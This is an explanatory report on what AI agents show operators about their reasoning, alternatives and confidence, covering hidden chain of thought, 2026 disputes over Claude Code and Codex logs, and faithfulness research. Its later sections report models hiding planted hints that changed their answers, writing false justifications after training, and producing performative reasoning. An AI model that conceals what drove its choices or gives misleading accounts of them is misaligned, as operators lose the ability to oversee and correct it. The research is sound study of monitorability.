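# Showing operators the reasoning, alternatives and confidence of AI agents: what transparency can and cannot deliver

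## What could an agent show its operator?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little step-by-step instruction. People use agents to fix software bugs, manage calendars and inboxes, and make purchases. The operator supervises the agent and must accept, correct or stop what it does. How well operators can do this depends partly on what the agent's interface displays. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) defined agent transparency as how well that interface lets an operator grasp the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. By this definition, a complete record does not make an agent transparent if the operator cannot make sense of it in time.

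### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A model by itself cannot book a flight or run a test. Surrounding software, which engineers often call a harness, gives it that reach. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software:

1. The software assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions and the working environment, and the user's request.
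2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command.
3. If the model requested a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request. The software presents that message, and control returns to the user.

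A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a much smaller example, in which a user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and the software runs the tests and returns three failures. The model then requests two file reads, followed by an edit and a second test run, which passes. It ends with one line of text reporting that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass.

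Before it answers or acts, a model may also write text for itself, called the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this helps the model plan, use tools, inspect alternatives and recover from ambiguity. The chain of thought is ordinary output that software can separate from the rest. For example, OpenAI's openly downloadable gpt-oss models write it to its own channel, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. In Codex, the reasoning from one step goes back to the model with the next request so the model can build on it, but it is encrypted so the user's computer cannot read it.

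A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and during a long run the prompt grows with every step. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted summary of the earlier content. After that, the operator may be reading the full history while the model works from the shorter list, which includes a summary the operator cannot read.

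### What a run leaves behind

An invented example shows what an operator could learn from each kind of material. An airline cancels a flight, and an operator tells an agent to rebook the business trip. The instruction does not mention night flights, but the agent assumes they are ruled out and searches only daytime departures. It finds three flights. Flight A costs €310 and requires a change of planes. Flight B costs €420 and is direct but non-refundable. Flight C costs €560 and is direct and refundable. The agent books Flight B.

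| Material | Who or what produces it | What it might contain in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model, often through a planning tool | Search for flights, compare them, book one, confirm |
| Chain of thought | The model, before it answers or acts | Perhaps "they won't want to fly overnight", then a comparison of A, B and C |
| Reasoning summary | Usually a model, sometimes a different one | "Compared three flights and chose a direct one" |
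| Action log | The surrounding software | A search limited to departures between 06:00 and 20:00, three results, a booking of B, the airline's reference |
| Final report | The model | "Your trip is rebooked on flight B, direct, arriving at 17:40" |
| Confidence score | The model, if someone asks it, or separate software | "90%" |

Whatever a display shows of a run, from any of these rows, makes up the trace.

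Most of the table consists of a model's own account of itself. Even the plan shown in Codex comes from the model, which calls a tool with a plan and an explanation as inputs. The loop Bolin describes has no step that compares later actions with that plan. The final report arrives when the model stops calling tools, and nothing in the basic loop checks it either. Anthropic's software does add some facts at that point that don't come from the model, such as the cost of the run and whether it hit a spending limit.

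According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the model that the user addresses does the thinking, but a different model writes the reasoning summary. The first model does not see the summary, so it cannot restore the remark about overnight flights if the summary drops it.

The action log is different because the software writes it. The model composes the search request, but the software records the request it ran and the results, whether or not the model mentions them again. This makes the log the best evidence of what happened, but poor evidence of why. The agent's assumption about night flights appears in the log as two departure times in the search, and an operator would have to notice them and guess the reason for them.

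The loop produces no confidence score, so a designer has to add one, either by asking the model for a number or by estimating it from other evidence. The designer also has to decide what the number refers to. "90%" might be the chance that the airline has accepted the booking, or the chance that the traveller would have chosen B. An operator who sees only a percentage next to a green tick can't tell which is meant.

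### Why, what else, and how likely

An operator looking at the booking may want to know why the agent chose B, what else it could have done, or how likely B is to be right. An explanation that answers one of these questions well can leave the other two unanswered.

If an agent says it chose B because "B is direct", that explains the choice only if directness affected it. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what caused the answer or action, and researchers have found chains of thought that leave out factors that influenced the result. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't identify the recommendation's real basis.

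"What else" is a question about decision points, the steps at which the agent could reasonably have done something different that would have changed the result. The obvious one in the rebooking run is the choice among A, B and C, but the agent made an earlier one when it set the hours of the search. A display that lists A and C as rejected options seems transparent but hides the earlier decision, which mattered more because it kept night flights off the list. The operator needs to see the assumption behind that decision, which the agent took as given because the instructions did not settle it. Mirsky and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough, and that people need to be able to spot what an agent has assumed, dispute it, and see how the dispute changes the result. The traveller's office, for example, could see "no night flights", strike it out, and get a new list.

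"How likely" calls for a number or a range, and a number can be judged separately on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well a score separates runs that succeed from runs that fail. If the agent reports 80% on each of ten bookings and eight turn out well, its calibration is perfect, but the identical scores don't help the operator find the two bad ones.

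*Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), divides the questions differently. It lists users' recurring questions as why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. That list suits someone who receives a finished decision. An operator can often still change the decision, so there should be a separate question about the options the agent passed over.

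### Before, during and after

The same information is more useful at some moments than at others. Before an action, the operator needs enough information to approve or refuse one specific step, such as booking flight B for €420 with no refund. Agent software can already pause for approval at this point. With Anthropic's development kit, a developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, or require approval for every call. If the operator refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the result of that call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Knowing about flights A and C is also most useful before the booking, because switching to either still costs nothing.

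During a run, the operator decides whether to let the agent continue. Much depends on monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is doing what was intended. An operator who sees the restricted search hours during the run can correct them, and the agent needs only one more search. Timing limits this kind of control. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an agent which hands a decision to a person has to allow for delays in the response and for actions already under way, and that the handover achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

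After a purchase, the operator can read everything but can no longer prevent it. They can accept the result, try to undo it, work out who was responsible, or change the instructions for next time. The survey by Raza and colleagues separates design-time, process-time and outcome-time, which puts both approving a purchase and watching a search in process-time. But to approve a purchase, the operator needs a short statement about one irreversible step, while to watch a search, they need a continuously updated view that makes deviations easy to see.

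### Three levels of transparency

The best-known scheme for deciding what such a display should show is older than language-model agents. Chen and colleagues devised it for people supervising military robots and unmanned vehicles. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how a person keeps track of a changing environment by perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The model applies the same progression to information about the agent.

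Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. It helps the operator decide whether the agent is working on the task the operator intended. One of the Army's examples was a robot that accompanies foot soldiers. If the robot's displayed goals match the operator's intent, the operator only has to keep watching. If they do not, the mismatch should be visible early.

Level 2 is the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. It covers resource limits, risks and trade-offs between alternatives, which are important for the rebooking case. This information should help the operator judge whether the proposed choice is sound. In one display the report describes, larger icons mark vehicles that could reach a target sooner, and opacity marks how well each is equipped for the mission. The operator can see at a glance that the agent passed over the closest vehicle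 because it lacked the equipment, and so need not overrule a correct choice that looked odd.

Level 3 is the projected outcome: the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in both. Operators use this information to decide whether to go ahead. If the plan relies on an old weather report, the operator should be able to see that and give the predicted outcome less weight. The report advises designers to consider ranges or confidence limits because people find bare numerical probabilities confusing.

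For the invented trip, a level 1 display would read "Rebooking the trip; proposed action: book flight B". Level 2 would add that the agent excluded night flights and preferred direct ones, that flight A is cheaper but requires a change of planes, and that flight C costs more but is refundable. Level 3 would add the expected arrival time, the chance of a delay, and the €420 loss if the meeting moves.

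Operators do not always need every level. Chen and colleagues say that in a time-sensitive situation the proposed action and the projected outcome, levels 1 and 3, may be enough. The scheme is still in use. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) uses transparency level as the first dimension of its design space, and suggests that people who know a task well can often infer an agent's intent from its visible actions alone.

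The Army report says explicitly that trust should fall when a display reveals an unreliable system, so the aim is not to make operators trust the agent more. The report sorts the operator's decisions by whether the agent was right and what the operator did. Suppose that the traveller would gladly have flown overnight, and that a night flight was the better choice. An operator who approves B then commits what the report calls misuse. Accepting a wrong output because the system produced it is usually called over-reliance. An operator who rejects B and books A has correctly doubted the agent but still chosen the wrong flight, which the report counts as a separate kind of error. Only an operator who finds the night flight decides correctly, and that requires knowing that the agent left night flights out. If B was the right flight, overriding it is disuse. A good display should reduce all of these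 failures, and several experiments have since tested whether displays built on the three levels do.

Assumptions are hard to place in this scheme. The exclusion of night flights is a constraint, so it belongs to level 2, but a list of constraints doesn't necessarily show which ones the operator set and which the agent supplied. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes an experiment that presented assumptions more clearly. In its fullest display, participants read that the length of a search was uncertain, and then "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly." The designers had put the assumption under uncertainty, next to the unknown it concerned. An equivalent line for the trip would be "You did not say whether night flights are acceptable; the agent assumed not", and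 an operator could act on that without reading anything else.

When the model is applied to language-model agents, the level 2 reasons come from a different source. In the Army's robot project, a planning program generated the constraints and passed events to a separate module for display, so the reasons on the screen came from the program that did the planning. A language-model agent's reasons are usually text that a model wrote, and a designer who displays that text as level 2 needs separate grounds to believe it describes how the agent chose.

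## What do today's agents show by default?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows customers the full chain of thought of its main commercial models. Both offer a summary instead, which developers using their newest models through the APIs have to request. Records of what an agent did are easier to get, though in 2026 both companies hid some information that operators had been using.

### What each developer shows

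Anthropic's API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to the company's models, has a setting called "display" that controls how much of the reasoning comes back. Anthropic's *Thinking*, as it stood in November 2026, lists three values, none of which returns the raw text of the reasoning. "Summarized" returns a readable summary. "Omitted" returns an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer's software cannot read but must send back with the next request. "Updates", still in beta, returns only the short notes that some models write between tool calls, such as "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token."

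The default setting is "omitted" on the Claude 5 models and on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while slightly older models return a summary unless the developer turns it off. In mid-2025, Anthropic still offered Claude Sonnet 3.7, which returned its reasoning in full. Developers can't reliably get around the setting by asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer. On several current models, the API may refuse such a request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

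Around the start of April 2026, Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code, its coding agent, by turning reasoning summaries off by default in interactive sessions. Users can restore them with one line in a settings file.

OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning through its API and returns a summary only if the developer requests one. The developer's organisation may have to verify its identity before it can get summaries from the latest models. The API does report how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model used for reasoning, and the customer pays for them. In one documented example, reasoning made up 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens in a response.

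Requesting a summary doesn't guarantee getting one. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault that left summaries empty on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. hyrax.dev (2026), a software vendor's blog, reported a similar fault in Codex in July. One user searched 3,467 saved sessions and found 194 with an empty placeholder where a summary should have been. This is only one user's count, but it suggests that a blank summary is weak evidence that the model had nothing to report.

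Google also added "thought summaries" to its Gemini API in May 2025. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the operator's own software instead receives everything the model writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an example. OpenAI intends their raw chain of thought for analysis and safety research, and tells developers not to show it to end users.

| Product | Full chain of thought | Reasoning shown by default | What an operator or developer can switch on |
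|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, Claude 5 models | No | None | A summary, or progress notes where the model writes them |
| Claude Code, interactive sessions | No | None | A summary |
| OpenAI's API, one agent | No | None | A summary, on models that support it |
| OpenAI's API, multi-agent mode (beta) | No | None | No summary available |
| gpt-oss, run by the developer | Yes | Whatever the developer chooses to show | All the text the model writes |

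Operators can see much more of an agent's actions. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the Codex app and command-line version both show the activity of subagents, the extra agents that a main agent starts to handle parts of a task. As of April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for when Codex pauses for approval, and the operator can set it to "never". Approval requests go to the operator by default, but an experimental setting sends eligible ones to another agent for review. An operator who uses that setting reviews fewer individual steps.

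### Claude Code and the missing file names

The first of the two disputes in 2026 was about a very small part of the action log. Claude Code used to list the names of the files it read, but version 2.1.20 replaced them with a line such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)", the Ukrainian site highload.tech reported in February in *Claude Code тепер приховує назви файлів, з якими він працював*. Pressing ctrl+o still showed the names, but developers objected to doing so repeatedly during a session.

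Some objected on security grounds, because a developer who sees file names as they appear can notice at once that the agent has opened a file of passwords, or one it had no reason to touch. Others used the names to correct the agent early. One chief technology officer on the discussion site Hacker News said that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of the business. He watched the first few seconds of a run to check that the agent was in the right place, then moved on to other work. A third complaint was about cost, because customers pay for the text a model processes, which is measured in tokens. Another user said that seeing the files had often let him interrupt and add context, saving thousands of tokens.

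Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the agent's longer runs produced more output than people could comfortably read in a terminal, the plain text window in which many programmers work. At launch, he said, the agent could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, and it now often ran for minutes, hours or days. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, and Cherny said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

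Cherny first pointed objectors to verbose mode, an existing setting that printed more detail. They replied that it printed far too much, including the model's reasoning and subagents' output, when they wanted only the file paths. Anthropic then changed verbose mode to show the paths and moved the other details behind the keyboard shortcut. This annoyed some people who had used verbose mode for those details, and confused others who assumed the mode still worked as before. Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. The condensed count stayed as the default.

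Cherny's point about volume is a good reason to collapse a list but a weaker reason to replace file names with a count, because operators can learn almost nothing from a count about whether the agent is on the right track. Several users asked him what they were supposed to do with the count, and he answered only that Anthropic did not want to hide everything. The file names are also part of the action log, which is the operator's best evidence of what happened.

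Some users wanted the reasoning back as well. One had used it to decide when to step in, because he often saw the model write that it needed to look into several things and then not do so. *Always Show Thinking*, a third-party modification to Claude Code, offered a way to restore the reasoning to the main view. By then, a request to show it on the code-hosting site GitHub had drawn 195 reactions.

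### Codex and the encrypted instructions

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a change into Codex that hid the instructions a main agent gives its subagents. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), a blog post, shows a log entry that read "Review the authentication changes and report regressions" before the change and ciphertext after it. OpenAI's servers encrypt the instruction before it reaches the user's computer. Codex stores it without decrypting it and sends it back when the subagent starts, and the servers then decrypt it for the subagent's model. The subagent's commands, output, code changes and final result remained readable.

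Suppose that the main agent in the previous section's invented rebooking example hands the flight search to a subagent, and the log shows a search limited to departures between 06:00 and 20:00. The main agent made the assumption about night flights if its instruction was "find a daytime flight", but the subagent made it if the instruction was just "find a flight". The operator needs to know which agent made the assumption to know where to make the correction, but can't tell from the log because the instruction is encrypted.

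In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported that the change applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger versions of that model, while the smallest, Luna, still used readable instructions. OpenAI had apparently returned GPT-5.5 to readable instructions after a period in which users could not turn encryption off. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, reported that the off switch in the settings file had no effect for Sol and Terra. Some developers also told The Decoder or wrote publicly that handovers were failing because the encrypted text could not be decrypted.

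Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, opened a public complaint on GitHub on 13 June. He proposed keeping the encrypted instruction for delivery and saving a readable copy beside it for audit. According to Vaughan, the complaint was still open on 27 July, with no official reply from OpenAI.

In November 2026, OpenAI's API documentation still defined the messages agents send one another in multi-agent mode as encrypted. The mode was available with all GPT-5.6 models and with newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can see which agent sent a message and which received it, but not its text. In the documentation's example, a subagent's message back to the main agent is encrypted too. Reasoning summaries do not work in this mode. The documentation describes these limits without justifying them.

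### What people who build these systems want to see

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at one large technology company about transparency in multi-agent systems. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer. Each had built a prototype or working multi-agent tool and used it in daily work. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common any view is, and people who supervise agents they did not build may want other things. The interviews are more useful for showing the range of things participants meant by "transparency".

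For some participants, transparency meant being able to find faults. One always wanted to know what information an agent had when it made a decision, because errors could enter at that point. Another wanted an audit log of what information the agents fetched, how they chose tools and what they sent each other. Codex's encrypted instructions would leave a gap in that log.

Other participants were thinking of users. Two wanted products to make clear what they cannot do, so that people would not rely on them for the wrong tasks. Several discussed visualizing how agents work together, but they disagreed about the form. One would accept a group chat or a flow diagram, depending on the work. Another objected that the interface need not be a chat just because the agents talk to each other. Participants also used "transparency" to mean published code that lets others repeat a result, and records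 that let a company check how an agent used sensitive data.

These wishes can conflict. Naik and colleagues point out that the detail a developer needs may overwhelm a user, and that a view simple enough for a user may leave out what an auditor needs. Any single default display will therefore disappoint someone, as Anthropic found with verbose mode.

The "Catch-22" of the title came from one participant, who thought businesses would need transparency to trust these systems and build them into their work over the long term. But the participant said potential customers first want proof that a system works, and transparency is not their main concern at that stage. Another participant said developers tend to start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. If they are right, developers are best placed to build a good record into a product but have the least reason to do so early on,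 and the people who later depend on the product have to ask for it. This is a plausible explanation for why agents show little by default, but two people's impressions are weak evidence for it.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers and outsiders have offered five main reasons for hiding this material. They don't all justify hiding the same things.

Protection against copying is probably the most important reason commercially. A rival can train a weaker model on a stronger model's output, a practice called distillation, and written reasoning is valuable training material. OpenAI has given this motive in general terms, listing competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the chain of thought when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Anthropic says only that summaries prevent "misuse". Users in a Hacker News discussion, *The text in Claude Code's "Extended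 Thinking" output*, guessed that this meant distillation, and the refusals labelled "reasoning_extraction" fit that guess. For the Codex instructions, only outsiders have inferred this motive. It would explain why OpenAI might resist Remizov's proposal, since a rival could become a customer and collect the readable copies on its own computer. A single instruction to review some code reveals little, but a rival could use a large collection to teach another model how to divide up work.

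The Decoder suggests privacy as a simpler explanation for why Codex encrypts its agents' instructions. OpenAI's API already uses encryption so that customers can carry a model's intermediate work from one request to the next without OpenAI storing it in readable form. OpenAI documents this use for reasoning, but has not said that it is why the agents' instructions are encrypted. Privacy could explain why the encrypted copy exists, but not why the customer has no readable copy, because OpenAI would not need to store a file kept on the customer's own machine. Vaughan notes that OpenAI can read the instructions, while a developer looking at the local files cannot.

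Anthropic says it condenses Claude Code's display to make it easier to read. That justifies putting details one click away, but not making them unavailable at any setting. Anthropic says it leaves reasoning summaries out of API responses so that the answer starts to appear sooner, which makes sense for an application that wouldn't display them anyway. Leaving them out doesn't save the customer money, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning either way.

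OpenAI also warns that a raw chain of thought may contain harmful content or reveal a developer's private instructions to the people using the developer's product. This concern is reasonable for a public chatbot, but much weaker when the operator wrote the private instructions or works for the company that did. In OpenAI's own products, a separate model writes the summary and blocks harmful material, so an operator reading the summary cannot tell whether something is missing because the original model never wrote it or because the summariser removed it.

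The remaining reason is that if customers could read every line of the reasoning, a company would have an incentive to train the model to make it look good, and the text might then reveal less about what the model is doing. OpenAI made a similar argument in its o1 announcement, saying that it wanted to be able to monitor reasoning it had not trained to please users. A later section considers whether such training has this effect. Even if it does, the damage would come from the training, and a company could show operators the text without training on their reactions. The argument is best read as a worry that companies would start such training once embarrassing reasoning began to circulate.

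### Which obstacles are technical?

Companies chose to leave out most of what these displays lack. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and the gpt-oss models still do. Codex logs contained readable instructions until June 2026, and Luna's logs still did in July. Codex has a setting for showing raw reasoning, but it works only when the company supplying the model provides that reasoning. Claude Code always had the file names, and Anthropic decided how many keystrokes users would need to see them.

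Withholding information can be justified, but the case is stronger for withholding raw reasoning from the public than for withholding an agent's instructions from the person responsible for its work. An operator who needs those instructions can choose a model that leaves them readable, or run an open-weight model, but may have to accept a less capable agent.

Some limits on what agents show are technical. Cherny said that many terminals are slow and flicker when a program prints a lot of text at once. Other programmers disputed this, saying that terminals have handled large volumes of text for decades and that the problem was how Anthropic had built its display. Cherny said that Anthropic had since rewritten that part of the software and could show more. Even with faster software, a log can contain several hundred tool calls, so someone still has to choose what an operator sees first.

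The harder limit is that some of the information does not exist yet. Even with every available setting switched on, an operator of Claude Code or Codex gets a summary of the reasoning and a record of actions. Neither necessarily includes the options the agent passed over or the assumptions it made. A designer has to add these, like a confidence score, before any display can show them.

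## Does the displayed reasoning match what drove the decision?

Even operators who can read a model's full reasoning can't assume it shows what drove the decision. Experiments since 2023 have found that the text often leaves out something that changed the answer. On easy questions, a model may also keep writing out its reasoning long after its answer has stopped changing, but on harder questions the answer often does depend on what the model writes. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often the written reasoning is misleading, because the measured rate varies with the model, the question and the scoring method. Almost all the evidence comes from exam questions and maths problems, not from agents at work.

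### Faithful, plausible, correct, complete

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines stated reasoning as faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. Readers can easily mistake other good qualities of the reasoning for faithfulness.

Suppose the agent in the invented rebooking example wrote that it chose flight B because "B is direct". That reason is plausible, because a travel manager would find it sensible, but it is unfaithful if the agent picked B because the booking page labelled it "recommended". The choice may still be correct, since the traveller may need a direct flight. A faithful explanation can also contain a mistake. If the agent rejected flight C because it misread the price as €650, then "C costs €650, which is too much" accurately gives the agent's reason even though the price is wrong.

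Completeness is harder to judge. If the agent chose flight B over A and C because B is direct, then "B is direct" is a faithful explanation, but it doesn't mention that night flights were excluded. Some omission is unavoidable, because a language model computes each word from a huge number of internal values and no readable text could report them all. An operator mainly needs to know which factors would have changed the decision had they been different.

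### Planting a hint

Usually nobody knows a model's real reasons, so there is nothing to compare the stated ones with. Researchers get around this by supplying a reason themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical version of the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
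3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Comparing the answers with and without the hint gives evidence of what changed the answer without relying on the model's stated reasoning, but any added text can change an answer. Because Young picked the hinted option at random from the three wrong ones, a random switch away from a correct answer would land on it about a third of the time. The test also covers only the planted hint, so a model that mentioned every hint could still omit other influences on its answer.

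Young credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023. They biased models with cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned them.

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The six kinds of hint were:

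- an expert's opinion
- the model's own supposed earlier answer
- a visual pattern that singled out one option
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a piece of code that revealed what an automatic grader expected
- an answer that supposedly came from unauthorised access.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader could not have taken length as a sign of full disclosure.

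The Anthropic team then rewarded models during training for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but according to Young they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Exame adds that they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer instead. This is more serious than omitting the hint, because it gives the operator a false argument to accept rather than only withholding a reason. Ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, raised the mention rate modestly before the gains levelled off.

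### Other models and other scorers

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases involving the five text-based hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic team's figure for a model of the same name. Young offers three possible explanations for the difference: more explicit hints, changes to the model since the earlier test, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

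The effect of the judge is measurable. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for 38 patterns of words gave a rate of 74.4%. The same search, with a panel of three language models to examine the cases it missed, gave 82.6%. Sonnet, which had to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The figure for the word search alone is doubtful, because the paper's own breakdown by type of hint works out at about 82%. The other two figures agree with their breakdowns:

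| Hint | What it told the model | Acknowledged, according to the search and panel | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | You chose this option in a previous conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Expert | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question give this as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this letter | 80.6% | 77.7% |
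| Leaked key | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods disagreed most about the professor hint. In 883 cases, the search and panel counted the hint as acknowledged and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in only 2 cases. Most of this disagreement reflects the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. A model might write that the professor says C, say that it will work out the problem itself, and then argue for C. A word search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a reader would think the argument had decided the answer.

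The choice of scorer also changes which model looks best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when scored by the search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh when scored by Sonnet, at 68.3%. If a buyer compares faithfulness percentages from two studies, the difference may therefore come from the scorers rather than the models.

All these rates refer to the full reasoning, which most operators of commercial agents never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) checked the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the answers.

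These figures are rough. The keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which could appear in a very long reasoning text for unrelated reasons. The prompt also required exactly one answer, which may have encouraged terse replies. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that an operator who reads only the agent's closing message will miss many influences that appeared in the full reasoning. Young did not test reasoning summaries, so it is unclear how many of them a summary would preserve.

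### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

A different kind of test leaves the question alone and interferes with the reasoning. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the text, the text probably wasn't producing it. Lanham and colleagues set out four versions of this in 2023, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **Cutting.** They stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
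- **Adding a mistake.** They had another model write an error into one sentence, then let the original model carry on from there.
- **Rewording.** They paraphrased the reasoning to see whether the model had hidden useful information in its choice of words.
- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether the model only needed the extra computation that comes with producing more text.

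One algebra question shows how adding a mistake to a model's reasoning can change its answer. In a made-up population, 30% own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, though the question still contained 24%. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

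Having the full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Filler text did not improve accuracy, so the model did not seem to benefit from extra computation alone. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the model did not seem to rely on codes hidden in the wording either. Larger models relied on their reasoning less on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without it.

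These tests show whether the written reasoning affects the answer, but not whether it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the model is already certain of its answer could still be accurate, and that reasoning which affects the answer could still be inaccurate. The model also would not normally write rows of dots or the planted errors, so its reaction to them may be a poor guide to its usual behaviour.

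### Reading the answer before the model writes it

With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used them to estimate when a model had settled on an answer. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict the model's final choice from its activations partway through the reasoning. They compared the probe with two other methods. One cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues had done. The other gave the partial reasoning to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the first model had committed to an answer.

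Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe could often predict the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning, well before Gemini could find any commitment to an answer in the text. On a question about what the term "New World Order" had meant, the probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. They call this kind of text performative.

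On GPQA, by contrast, the probe began near chance and its accuracy rose gradually as the reasoning went on. The team measured the difference between how quickly the probe improved and how quickly Gemini did, where a value near zero means that the text kept pace with the internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap shrank on the harder questions but did not disappear.

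Operators cannot depend on expressions of doubt, such as "wait, let me reconsider", as a sign that a model was still undecided. The paper's abstract says that such moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large internal shifts, but its data for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU are less clear-cut. Changes of course made up 4.5% of steps in responses where the model was less settled, and 2.0% in those where it was settled from the start, meaning that the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. The team found no consistent pattern in whether the written reconsideration came before or after the internal change.

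Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that hidden states should be the default object of study, but treats probe results alone as evidence only about timing. A probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer. To show that the model uses that information, researchers would have to alter the information and see the answer change. Boppana and colleagues also have some support that doesn't depend on probes. When they cut the model off and made it answer early, it often gave the same answer as it did after its full reasoning. Neither method can show that the written reasons are false, because a model may reach an answer almost immediately for the same reasons it later writes out.

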